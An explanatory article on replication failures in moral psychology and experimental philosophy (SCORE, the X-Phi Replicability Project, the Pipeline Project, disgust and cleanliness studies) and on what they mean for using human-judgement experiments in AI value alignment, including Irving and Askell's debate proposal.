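# Replication failures in moral psychology and what they mean for using experiments to guide AI

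## What replication tests, and why AI designers look to moral psychology

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong, and of what leads them to act on those judgements or against them. Experimental ethics, a branch of experimental philosophy, brings the same methods to questions that philosophers had mostly answered by reflection, such as whether people blame someone for a harm that he foresaw but did not intend. Researchers in both fields rely heavily on vignettes, short written cases that participants judge. An invented example shows the form:

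> Dana finds a wallet on a train. It holds 200 dollars and the owner's address. She keeps the money and posts the empty wallet back. How wrong was this, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong)?

The experimenter tests different groups under different conditions and compares their answers. She can change the case, for instance by making the owner rich, or keep the case the same and change the participant's surroundings, such as the noise in the room.

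Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are interested in this research because of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct accord with human values. Those values are hard to write down as precise rules, so experiments on what people judge to be right seem a natural place to find them. But over the past fifteen years or so, other teams have repeated many well-known psychological experiments, and a large share of the results did not recur. A designer who uses such a result may be relying on a pattern that appeared by chance in one sample.

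### Repeating a study

Suppose a team reports that people in a room with traffic noise judge Dana more harshly than people in a quiet room. In a direct replication, a second team follows the original method as closely as possible (the same vignette, noise and scale) with new participants, to see whether the result recurs. In a conceptual replication, the second team tests the same idea with a different method, such as using a crying baby instead of traffic and a vignette about tax instead of the wallet.

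A successful conceptual replication supports the idea more broadly than a second run of the wallet study could, but a failed one is hard to interpret, because anyone who believes in the effect can blame the new method. It is harder to blame the method when a direct replication fails, so most of the dispute over psychology's reliability has focused on direct replications. Some projects run a multi-lab replication, in which many laboratories follow one protocol and pool their results. This gives researchers a large sample and lets them see whether the effect varies from place to place.

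### How a chance result reaches print

Any two groups of people will rate Dana a little differently, even if noise has no effect. To decide whether a difference deserves attention, researchers compute a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if noise had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With this threshold, about one in twenty tests of a non-existent effect will come out significant.

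Effect size is separate from significance. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. If noise raises the average rating by 0.6 points and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, d is 0.4. Researchers also use the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.4 corresponds to an r of about 0.2.

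Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. It depends mainly on the number of participants. With 38 people in each room, a study of a true effect of 0.4 has power of about 0.4, so it will miss the effect more often than not. With 100 in each room, power rises to about 0.8.

Studies with low power also tend to overstate the effects they detect. With 38 people per room, only an observed d of roughly 0.46 or more counts as significant, so if the true effect is 0.4, every significant result in the expected direction overstates it. If researchers published all their results, the overestimates and underestimates would balance. But journals and authors tend to publish positive results and leave out null ones, which is called publication bias, so readers see the overestimates. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural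 sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) extracted 3,066 claims from a sample of 200 papers, whether or not the results were significant, and estimated that 89.6% were. Even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, studies with power of 0.8 would have produced significant results only 80% of the time.

### What share of significant results are true

People often take a p-value below 0.05 to mean that a finding has a 95% chance of being true. It means nothing of the kind. The chance that a significant finding is true depends also on the power of the study and on the prior, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true to begin with:

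share of significant results that are true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × 0.05)

The top line counts true effects that reach significance, and the bottom line adds the false positives expected at the 5% rate. John Ioannidis made this reasoning famous in his 2005 paper *Why most published research findings are false*.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 0.2, so that 200 are true and 800 are false. At a power of 0.4, they detect 80 of the true effects. With a false positive rate of 5%, they also get 40 false positives, so 67% of their 120 significant results are true. Raising the power to 0.8 doubles the true effects detected to 160 while the false positives stay at 40, which lifts the share to 80%. The prior matters at least as much. A field that pursues surprising hypotheses has a low prior, and at a prior of 0.05, fewer than half of the significant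 results are true even with a power of 0.8.

All of this assumes that each team runs one test, chosen beforehand. In practice, researchers make many choices after seeing the data, such as which participants to exclude, when to stop recruiting, and which of several questions to treat as the outcome. Flexible analysis means letting the results influence these choices, often in good faith. Suppose the noise researchers ask about wrongness, blame and punishment, and report whichever question gives a significant result. If the three answers are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. True effects also become easier to find, so power rises from 0.4 to 0.78. Even so, the share of positive results that are true falls from 0.67 to 0.58. For studies that began with power of 0.8, the drop is steeper, from 0.80 to 0.63, because their power could not rise much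 further.

Real outcome measures overlap, which weakens this trick, but researchers can combine several tricks in one study. Registered reports address both flexible analysis and publication bias. A journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before the team collects any data. The team then has little room to choose an analysis by its result, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the results.

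### How often findings recur

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) was the first large attempt to measure the problem in psychology. It reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were on average half as large as those in the originals.

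The best evidence now comes from a much broader project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). It was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research funder within the US Department of Defense. In its replication arm, which *Nature* published in April 2026, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers. These papers were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. The teams obtained the original materials where they could and registered their analysis plans in advance. Peer reviewers, including an original author if one agreed, assessed each design. Some teams collected new data, and others tested the claim on existing data that the original study had not used.

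A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of individual claims replicated. Counting by paper keeps papers with many tested claims from dominating the result. Another 40.4% of papers gave null results, and about 9.7% gave significant results in a different direction from the original. Chance would produce only 2.5% of such results if none of the effects existed, so some of the original effects may depend on the setting and may even reverse.

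The median effect size (r) fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, and that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. In psychology, 49.0% of 58 papers replicated, and the median r fell from 0.29 to 0.11. The 49.0% rate covers the whole discipline, including health psychology, so it can't be used as the rate for moral psychology.

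The way studies were selected affects how to interpret these numbers. Tyner and colleagues drew 1,500 eligible papers from a stratified random sample, but teams started work only on the 198 that matched their skills and budgets, and finished 164. Nobody knows whether the studies that were too expensive to repeat would have done better or worse. Tyner and colleagues also selected only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so some decline in effect size was inevitable even if the original research was honest and careful.

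### What counts as a failure

The figure of 49.3% depends on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and the replication in a meta-analysis and checking whether the combined result is significant. This test is generous because every original result was positive and is included in the pooled data. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the new data. A replication can fail this test by finding a real effect that is smaller, or even larger, than the original. The "small telescopes" method tests whether the new effect is so small that the original study, with its sample, could hardly have detected it. If so, the original evidence was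 weak, even if the claim is true.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested these criteria with simulations tailored to the SCORE data. At typical sample sizes, none could reliably establish from one original study and one replication whether the replication had succeeded. A reanalysis that corrected the originals for likely bias gave estimates much closer to the replications than to the originals. It also rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. Many of the effects that "failed" to replicate may therefore exist, but at a fraction of their published size. That can partly vindicate a theorist, but an effect that small may be little more useful than a null result to someone who wants to design a system around it.

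A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. The new team may have missed a real effect through sampling error. Tyner and colleagues used large samples to reduce this risk, and their median power was 99.6%, but they calculated power for the effect size in the original paper. They would be more likely to miss a true effect that was much smaller. The new team may also have made mistakes in following the protocol, or changed something that mattered without knowing it. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The choice depends on a theory of which features produce the effect, and that theory may be wrong. Vignettes raise the same problem because prices and customs change.

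A successful replication also doesn't prove that the original researchers understood what they had found. If the noisy room was also hotter than the quiet one, a faithful repetition would reproduce both the difference and the mistake about its cause. This limit matters especially in moral psychology, because a replication can establish that people give a certain answer under certain conditions even though that answer may be morally wrong.

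### Can anyone tell in advance which findings will fail?

Replications are slow and expensive, and the SCORE programme was set up partly to find a cheaper substitute. Human forecasts did moderately well in Mody and colleagues (2026), *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, which compared two methods on a corpus of 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys for rewards and traded assets whose value depended on whether a finding replicated. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and the researchers combined their estimates. Both methods had a median score of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that about three times in four, a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that failed. When the forecasters had to give a yes or no, the markets were right 73%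 of the time and the groups 68%. These figures rest on only 37 completed replications. Experience may matter less than one would expect. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), beginners and more experienced participants both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them.

Machines did worse, at least at first. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe three AI systems they built to predict the experts' assessments. The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

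In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated much of SCORE, describes a public competition for automated forecasts that it opened in 2025. It scored entries by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better and answering "50%" to everything would score 0.25. No team beat that baseline in the first round. All fifteen did in the second, when about 78% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, compared with 33% of those with the lowest. The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour instead of SCORE claims, and only eight of fifteen teams beat the baseline. The models still ranked claims fairly well (61% of the highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest-rated), but their forecasts for the highest-rated claims were too confident. The change of subject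 or the small number of claims may explain the weaker results. Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, report that hybrid markets, which combine human and machine forecasts, mostly match or outperform purely artificial ones.

A forecast of this quality can help a funder decide which studies to repeat first, but it is a poor basis for trusting a single finding, since even the better human method was wrong about one claim in four. Other shortcuts look no more promising. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, a team of 86 authors led by Abatayo compared the measures of credibility across SCORE and found them only weakly related to one another. Finding out whether a particular moral finding holds therefore requires looking at the attempts to repeat it.

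### Three ways to use experiments in designing AI

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that AI research should include experiments on people. They started from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules, and that people often cannot report the reasoning behind their own intuitions. Developers can instead ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and optimise the AI system to score well on that model.

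Irving and Askell think that people do not answer such questions reliably. If they did, the only remaining uncertainty would be about the machine learning. People have biases, including a bias towards their own group, lack the knowledge that some questions require, and cannot think through very large problems. Because of these weaknesses, the quality of their answers will depend on how they are asked. Which way of asking is best is a question about human psychology that work on algorithms will not settle.

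Experiments could inform the design of an AI system in at least three ways, and the same paper contains an example of each. The most direct is to train the system to imitate human judgements. By 2019, developers had already trained systems this way to play Atari games and control simple robots, using people's answers about which behaviour was better. A vignette study can supply moral judgements in the same form.

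Designers can also use findings about the causes of judgements to correct those judgements. For example, people discount the future hyperbolically, which means they give extra weight to whatever is immediate and then regret it. Some researchers allow for this when they infer preferences from behaviour, so that the system does not treat momentary impatience as a considered wish, but how well this works depends on how accurate the psychology is.

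Finally, a theory of human values can give a system a starting point before it learns from individual answers. Irving and Askell cite work by Graham and colleagues, who argue that political views differ because people place different weights on a few fundamental moral considerations. A designer who accepted that theory could use it to predict which disagreements will persist even after reflection. Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron have proposed replicating the relevant psychology before anyone uses it this way.

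### Experiments on the method itself

Irving and Askell mainly proposed running new experiments to test alignment methods, rather than borrowing published findings. Their main example is debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that true answers are the easiest to defend, but this depends on the judge. Debate may help a good judge reach conclusions she could not have reached alone, while a biased judge rewards the debater who plays to her bias.

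AI systems could not yet hold such debates in natural language in 2019, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play all the parts. They described a few informal trials, but did not offer the transcripts as real data. In one trial, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was before a judge who could check a single pixel. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell doubted that this would carry over to machines, because the judge could expose a human liar by demanding many details in fifteen seconds. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert had little chance to hear from the judge and never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell then let the judge ask questions throughout, and in the next debate every judge identified the honest side.

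Such experiments may be easier than ordinary social science because alignment researchers want good answers, whereas psychologists want to know how people behave in daily life. Alignment researchers are therefore free to train the judges, screen out the poor ones or give up on questions that people answer badly. Irving and Askell add that a relative result may be enough, since it would help to know that one form of debate is reliably better than another, even without knowing how good either is.

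That last argument offers less protection than it seems to. A comparison between two forms of debate is an experiment with two groups, so it needs the same statistical power and restraint in analysis as the study of Dana and the noisy room. Irving and Askell expected to test many variations of debate and many ways of improving judges, and they recognized that this would make statistical significance harder to achieve. Running so many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. They worried most about this kind of error, where an experiment appears to show that an alignment method works when it does not.

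## Forty experimental philosophy studies repeated

Joshua Knobe's study of side effects, which are outcomes that someone foresees but does not aim at, is probably the best-known experiment in experimental philosophy. Philosophers disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan public park.

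Knobe gave each person one of two vignettes at random. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can make. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the help version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent. Yet 82% of those who read the harm version said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said that he helped it intentionally.

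Knobe then moved the story to a battlefield, in case the result depended on how people see corporations. A lieutenant gives an order because he wants to capture a hill, and he does not care about its side effect. In the harm version, the order puts his soldiers in the line of fire, and in the help version, it takes them out of it. Of 42 new participants, 77% of those who read the harm version called the side effect intentional, compared with 30% of those who read the help version. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise each man deserved, from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and participants who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional (r = 0.53). He suggested that people may call harmful side effects intentional more often because they are more willing to blame than to praise.

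### The record of the chairman study

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the chairman study across multiple labs. It found an effect of d = 1.75 (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 1.80), according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. This is larger than the original effect of 1.45, which is unusual for a replication. The effect is also large enough for a classroom exercise. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes students who put the questions to people on their campus and got the same pattern. If the true effect is 1.45, a study with 78 participants will produce a significant result more than 99 times in 100.

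At least one study, Rasouli Manesh's *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, which tested whether the effect replicates, reports results contrary to Knobe's original findings. Rasouli Manesh wrote eight harm scenarios and eight help scenarios and gave each to 26 Iranian university students. This was a conceptual replication with new scenarios, so the difference could come from the stories or from the culture. It is a reason for caution about extending the asymmetry to all side effects and all places, but it does little to weaken the result for the chairman.

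A 1997 finding by Bertram Malle and Knobe, that people largely agree on which behaviours are intentional, has also held up. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that again found high agreement. Malle and Knobe had also concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about, but Knobe withdrew that conclusion in the 2003 paper, calling it too hasty.

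Kirfel and Phillips (2022) observe that debate now centres on why norm violations affect such judgements. Edouard Machery, for example, has proposed that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in exchange for profit, but do not see the help as a cost. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman raised a more basic doubt. Knobe noted in a reply that they accepted his claim about how people use the word "intentionally" but worried about what that use reveals. People may say it partly to express blame. If so, an AI system trained to imitate their answers would learn to attribute intention wherever it detected fault, and further replications could not settle whether that was a mistake.

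### How the forty studies were chosen

The most famous result in a field may not be typical of it. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) examines how well the field's results replicate overall. In the X-Phi Replicability Project ("x-phi" is short for experimental philosophy), 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015.

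They worked from an online list that largely mirrored the experimental philosophy category of PhilPapers, a database of philosophical writing. For each year they took the most cited paper and added others at random. They kept papers with null results if the authors had based a substantial claim on them. When a paper contained several studies, the teams repeated the first one by default.

Cova and colleagues replaced some papers. They dropped a 2006 paper by Malle because the data he supplied for his first study did not completely match the published results, though they add that his later studies found a similar effect. They dropped another 2006 paper because repeating it would have taken too many resources. The sample therefore leans towards studies that need few resources, which suits a field that relies on short questionnaires but means the sample is not perfectly random.

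The median sample size was 85 in the original studies and 183 in the repetitions. With 85 participants split into two equal groups, a study has a power of 0.8 to detect an effect of about d = 0.6. With 183, it has the same power to detect an effect of about d = 0.4. The repetitions were therefore better at finding moderate effects, though many could still have missed a small one.

### Three ways of counting successes

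Each team first judged whether the original result had replicated, and by that standard 31 of 40 studies did (77.5%). Cova and colleagues then checked for a significant result in the original direction. They could apply this test to 37 studies, and 29 passed (78.4%).

The third test compared effect sizes. A study passed if the original effect lay within the replication's 95% confidence interval or below it, since a larger effect than expected gave the original hypothesis even more support. By this test, 24 of 34 studies passed (70.6%). Cova and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict. When they required only that the new effect exceed the lower end of the original's confidence interval, 28 passed (82.4%). They used the more cautious figure of about 70% to summarise the whole project.

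Cova and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since Knobe and Machery are among the authors and their own early studies were in the sample. Each team also judged whether its own replication had succeeded, which left room for generosity. But the test of significance left much less room, and it gave almost the same replication rate. Cova and colleagues also counted a 2004 study led by Machery among the failures.

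### Changing the case or changing the surroundings

The replication rate averaged about 70%, but it differed greatly between types of study. Cova and colleagues sorted the studies by what the experimenters had varied. A content-based effect, such as Knobe's result, is a change in judgement caused by changing what happens in the case. A context-based effect is caused by something outside the case, such as a smell, a preceding task or the traffic noise in the study of Dana. A demographic effect is a difference between groups of people, such as men and women, who judge the same case in the same setting.

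Cova and colleagues also applied this sorting to the general psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration had repeated. The rates below for experimental philosophy are based on the teams' own verdicts.

| Type of effect | Experimental philosophy studies | Share that replicated | Share in general psychology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Content-based | 31 | 90.3% | 64.5% |
| Context-based | 4 | 25% | 20.5% |
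| Demographic | 4 | 25% | 31.3% |

One study fitted none of the three groups. The 25% in each of the last two rows is weak evidence because it comes from only four studies, one of which replicated. The 95% confidence interval for the true replication rate is about 1% to 81% in each of those rows, compared with about 74% to 98% for the content-based studies, of which 28 out of 31 replicated.

Combining the two small groups makes the contrast more convincing. Two of those eight studies replicated, and a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand samples if replication were unrelated to the type of effect. The separate sample of psychology studies shows the same ordering, with content-based effects replicating much more often than the other two types.

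The demographic row is the weaker of the two because its three failures are not alike. In one, the original study found no difference between groups and the new team found one, so the failure is evidence for a demographic difference. Another was a failure to replicate Machery's finding that Western and Chinese students have different intuitions about what names refer to, but other researchers have replicated that difference several times, including in children. Cova and colleagues warn against reading the low rate as evidence that groups do not differ.

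Even the sorting involved some judgement. An earlier version of the paper listed five demographic studies and 30 content-based ones. After comments from readers, including the philosopher Wesley Buckwalter, Cova and colleagues reclassified one of the demographic studies as content-based. If they hadn't, the replication rate for demographic studies would have been 40% if that study had replicated and 20% if it hadn't.

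The result for context-based studies is harder to explain away, and moral psychologists have often used this kind of study. Examples include trolley experiments on distraction and on reflection, and most experiments on smells and cleanliness.

### Why so many held

The mix of effects accounts for roughly half of the gap in replication rates between experimental philosophy and general psychology. If each type of study in the sample had replicated only as often as it did in general psychology, about 22 of the 39 sorted studies (57%) would have succeeded. In fact 30 did (77%), while the Open Science Collaboration's overall rate for psychology was 36%.

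Some of the other half may come from which study each project repeated. The Open Science Collaboration told its teams to repeat the last study in a paper, while Cova and colleagues' teams usually repeated the first. Psychologists often open a paper with the basic effect and close it with a subtler variation. A basic effect is probably easier to replicate, and if so, the comparison makes experimental philosophy look more reliable relative to psychology than it is.

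Cova and colleagues also consider the habits of the field. Vignette surveys cost little, so a philosopher who doubts a result can run the study again before publishing it. Null results are easier to publish than in psychology. For instance, philosophers treated it as a discovery when several papers reported that practical stakes make no difference to whether people say someone knows something. The community is small enough for its members to watch one another, and early on they shared resources such as online survey accounts, which made inconvenient studies harder to hide. Cova and colleagues mention a "more cynical" possibility, that philosophers know too little statistics to misuse the complicated models that can produce false findings.

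Good research habits, or not knowing how to massage statistics, should have helped every type of study replicate. But the context-based studies replicated about as poorly as they did in psychology. There were only four of them, too few to rule out good habits as an explanation, but they don't support it.

A simpler explanation is that the studies tested different kinds of hypothesis. When an experimenter changes what happens in a story, she usually changes something that participants notice and consider relevant to the question. Such hypotheses have a high prior, and the effects tend to be large enough to give even a modest study good power. With a prior of 0.5 and power of 0.9, 95% of significant results are true. The hypothesis that a background noise changes moral judgement has a much lower prior, and the effect is likely to be small if it exists. With a prior of 0.1 and power of 0.3,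 only 40% of significant results are true. These priors are invented, but the contrast would produce a pattern like the one in the table even if all the researchers were equally honest and skilled.

### An effect too small for its conclusion

A count of successes and failures can also miss that an effect may be real but too small to support what the original researchers concluded from it. A 2007 study by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe is a good example. They described a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens, including every human decision. When they asked in general terms whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. But when they described a man there who kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible.

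Nichols and Knobe suspected that the horror of the second case was distorting people's judgement, so they compared two crimes in the same universe. They found that 64% held a rapist fully responsible, compared with 23% for a man who cheated on his taxes. They took this as evidence that strong emotion leads people to assign responsibility in ways that contradict their own theory of it. This is a debunking argument, which claims that a moral judgement deserves less trust because of what causes it. If it works, philosophers can set aside the answers about the murderer and rely on the less emotional answers to the general question.

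Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, pooled the studies that had tested whether emotion affects judgments about free will and moral responsibility. Published studies alone might have exaggerated the effect, so Feltz first asked colleagues, in *Calling for unpublished studies about free will, moral responsibility, and affect*, for any unpublished experiment that described determinism, asked about free will or responsibility, and varied the emotional content. The pooled evidence showed that emotion has a small influence, and Feltz and Cova concluded that beliefs in free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions".

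A small influence of emotion cannot support the debunking argument. Suppose emotion accounts for five percentage points of the 64% who held the rapist responsible. Without it, 59% would still do so. Emotion would not explain most of the judgements, so a philosopher would need another reason to dismiss them. A designer who wanted to "correct" human judgements for the influence of emotion before training an AI system on them would also need to know how large that influence was, because a correction based on the 41-point gap in the original study would remove far more than the distortion.

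### Ten findings repeated before publication

Every study in Cova and colleagues' sample had already been selected for publication. *The Pipeline Project*, by Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues, avoided that selection by repeating findings before they reached a journal. Eric Luis Uhlmann, a psychologist at the business school INSEAD, and his collaborators offered for replication all ten moral judgement effects that they had found but not yet published as of August 2014. They invited 25 laboratories that had relevant expertise and access to participants who should show the effects according to the original researchers' theories. This made it difficult to blame a failed replication on incompetent replicators or unsuitable participants, as original researchers often do.

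Six of the ten studies tested the idea that people judge an act partly by what it reveals about character. *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects* (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016) reproduces in full a vignette from one of them, about two assistants. Karen gives mice tumours with radiation and then injects them with experimental cancer drugs. Lisa shampoos gerbils for wealthy customers and ties bows on them. Participants rated Karen's acts as more praiseworthy than Lisa's but thought Karen was the worse person.

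The original studies had between 46 and 265 participants. The replications, run in six countries and four languages, had around 3,000 or more for nearly every effect. The laboratories excluded no participants, and all but one collected their data under a preregistered analysis plan. The table below gives the sample sizes from Tierney and colleagues, with the outcomes.

| Original finding | Original sample | Replication sample | Outcome |
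|---|---:|---:|---|
| A manager who mistreats only racial minorities is more blameworthy than one who mistreats everyone | 46 | 3,040 | Held, with a larger effect |
| An animal researcher does more praiseworthy acts than a pet groomer but is a worse person | 79 | 3,016 | Held |
| An animal rights activist caught hunting is more immoral than a big game hunter | 192 | 3,708 | Held |
| A company that airbrushes a model's skin is more dishonest than one that hires a model with perfect skin | 114 | 3,592 | Held |
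| Corporate executives are more likely to burn in hell than vandals | 158 | 3,430 | Held |
| People who find an economic policy unfair also think it bad for the economy | 226 | 3,192 | Held |
| A company that spends more on advertising its charity than on the charity itself is worse than one that gives nothing | 130 | 3,133 | Held, with a smaller effect |
| Leaving a full tip in pennies is worse than leaving a smaller tip in notes | 79 | 3,706 | Held in the US, varied elsewhere |
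| A company that does not respond to an accusation looks as bad as one found guilty | 158 | 3,820 | Failed |
| A small perk damages the head of a charity but not the head of a company | 265 | 2,888 | Failed |

Schweinsberg and colleagues put the replication rate at 60% to 80%, depending on how one counts the two qualified successes. Single laboratories often missed effects that were clear in the combined data, so a reader who saw only one of those attempts might have wrongly dismissed the finding. The original evidence for the hunting activist effect was weak, since the data were only about 1.1 times as likely if the effect existed as if it did not, but the effect still appeared in the larger sample.

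These results fit the pattern in Cova and colleagues' sample. Schweinsberg and colleagues chose moral judgement studies partly because the studies used straightforward scenarios and did not depend on delicately manipulating participants' mood or mindset. The project therefore supports confidence in content-based effects but has no bearing on context-based ones. It also covers only work by one research group and its collaborators, and the replicators probably hoped to confirm findings that they would publish together.

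Uhlmann and his collaborators expected all ten effects to appear in every laboratory, but six were significantly larger in the United States than elsewhere. Americans disapproved of the tip in pennies (d = 0.74), while the effect in other countries was smaller and varied widely. In the Netherlands it reversed (d = −0.46), and participants thought worse of the person who left less money. Schweinsberg and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that tipping customs may explain this. A designer who took the American answers as a general rule about stinginess and insult would have been wrong about how the Dutch participants judged the two tippers.

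### When the original finding was a null result

Both failures in the Pipeline Project involved a claim of no difference. In the study of accused companies, participants rated a company that did not respond to an accusation at 3.93 out of 9 and a company found guilty at 3.97. The original researchers inferred that people presume guilt. In the replication, the averages were 3.42 and 3.70, so participants thought significantly worse of the company that had not responded, which a presumption of guilt does not explain. The original study had roughly 38 people in each of its four groups, which gave it about a one in nine chance of detecting a difference as small as the replication's (about d = 0.17), so its null result was weak evidence that people judged the two companies alike.

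The study of perks went wrong in the same way. The original researchers found that a small perk hurt the reputation of a charity's leader but had no significant effect on that of a company's leader. They concluded that people hold charities to a higher standard. When the study was repeated with ten times as many participants, the perk hurt both leaders' reputations equally.

A null result can also become significant when the same data are analysed differently. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) revisits whether people weigh intention differently when they judge harm and when they judge impurity, a question on which Kupfer and colleagues had reported a null result. Researchers usually analyse ratings as if the step from 1 to 2 were the same size as the step from 6 to 7, although a scale like the one for Dana's wallet only puts the answers in order. Kupfer and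 colleagues' result becomes significant under a model that assumes only the order. The 2026 findings do not decide between the two main explanations, because they are compatible both with separate mental systems for harm and purity and with a single system that treats intention differently in each.

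## Cleanliness, disgust and the severity of moral judgement

Only one of the four context-based studies in Cova and colleagues' sample replicated. Some of the most famous context effects concern disgust. Psychologists proposed that feeling disgusted makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly, and that feeling clean makes them judge it more mildly. They argued that disgust evolved to protect the body from germs, parasites and spoilt food, and that people later extended it to conduct. If so, a bad smell could make someone judge an unrelated act more harshly.

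Several experiments seemed to show that disgust makes moral judgements more severe. In 2008, Simone Schnall, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported harsher judgements from people who smelled something foul, worked in a dirty room, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a disgusting film. The effect appeared even when the act being judged was not disgusting, and making people sad did not produce it. Other researchers tested whether thinking about immorality brings cleanliness to mind. Lee and Schwarz describe an experiment in which people who had recalled an immoral act of their own were more likely to complete the fragment "W _ _ H" as "WASH".

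These findings supported Haidt's social intuitionist model, which holds that people reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and usually find their reasons afterwards. Nobody would cite a smell in the room as a reason to condemn a thief, so if the smell made the verdict harsher, something other than reasoning must have influenced it. The findings also invited a debunking argument, since a verdict that depends on the state of the room seems less trustworthy. Medical Xpress' *Cleanliness can compromise moral judgment* (2008) quotes Schnall applying the idea to a juror who washes before giving a verdict.

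### The word task and the sink

*With a Clean Conscience* (Schnall, Benton and Harvey, 2008) tested the cleanliness half of the theory on students at the University of Plymouth. In the first experiment, 40 students each received 40 sets of four words and underlined three words in each set that could form a sentence. For half the students, 20 of the sets contained words such as "pure", "washed" and "immaculate". This technique, called priming, is meant to activate an idea without drawing attention to it.

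The students then rated how wrong six acts were, from 0 (perfectly OK) to 9 (extremely wrong):

- eating one's own dead dog
- diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five
- keeping the money from a lost wallet
- killing a terminally ill survivor of a plane crash to avoid starving
- putting false information on a résumé
- using a kitten for sexual arousal

The average rating was 4.98 after the cleanliness words and 5.81 after neutral words, a difference of d = −0.60. (Here and below, a negative d means that cleanliness made judgements milder.) The difference was in the same direction for all six vignettes, but it was significant only for the kitten vignette.

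In the second experiment, 44 students watched a three-minute clip from the film *Trainspotting* that earlier research had found strongly disgusting. They then moved to another room to rate the same six acts on a seven-point scale. The experimenter told half of them that the new room was a staff room that had to be kept clean and tidy, and asked them to wash their hands. One student refused, leaving 43. Those who washed gave milder ratings (d = −0.85).

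Even at face value, these results are weaker evidence about emotion than the theory might suggest. The word task did not change how the students rated their own emotions, and Schnall and colleagues concluded that intuition can work without emotion. In the second experiment, they assumed that washing reduced disgust but did not measure disgust again afterwards, to avoid drawing attention to the washing. They also acknowledged that the instruction about a clean and tidy room could itself have primed the idea of cleanliness.

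### How much small studies exaggerate

With 20 people in each group, a difference must be large to count as significant. The threshold is about twice the standard error, which measures how much the observed difference would vary from sample to sample:

smallest significant d = 2.02 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.64

Suppose cleanliness does make judgements milder, but the true effect size is only 0.2. In a small enough study, every significant result in the expected direction will then overstate the effect at least threefold. The table shows how the overstatement changes with the size of the study.

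| People per group | Smallest significant d | Power if the true d is 0.2 | Average d among significant results in the right direction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.64 | 9% | about 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | about 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% | about 0.22 |

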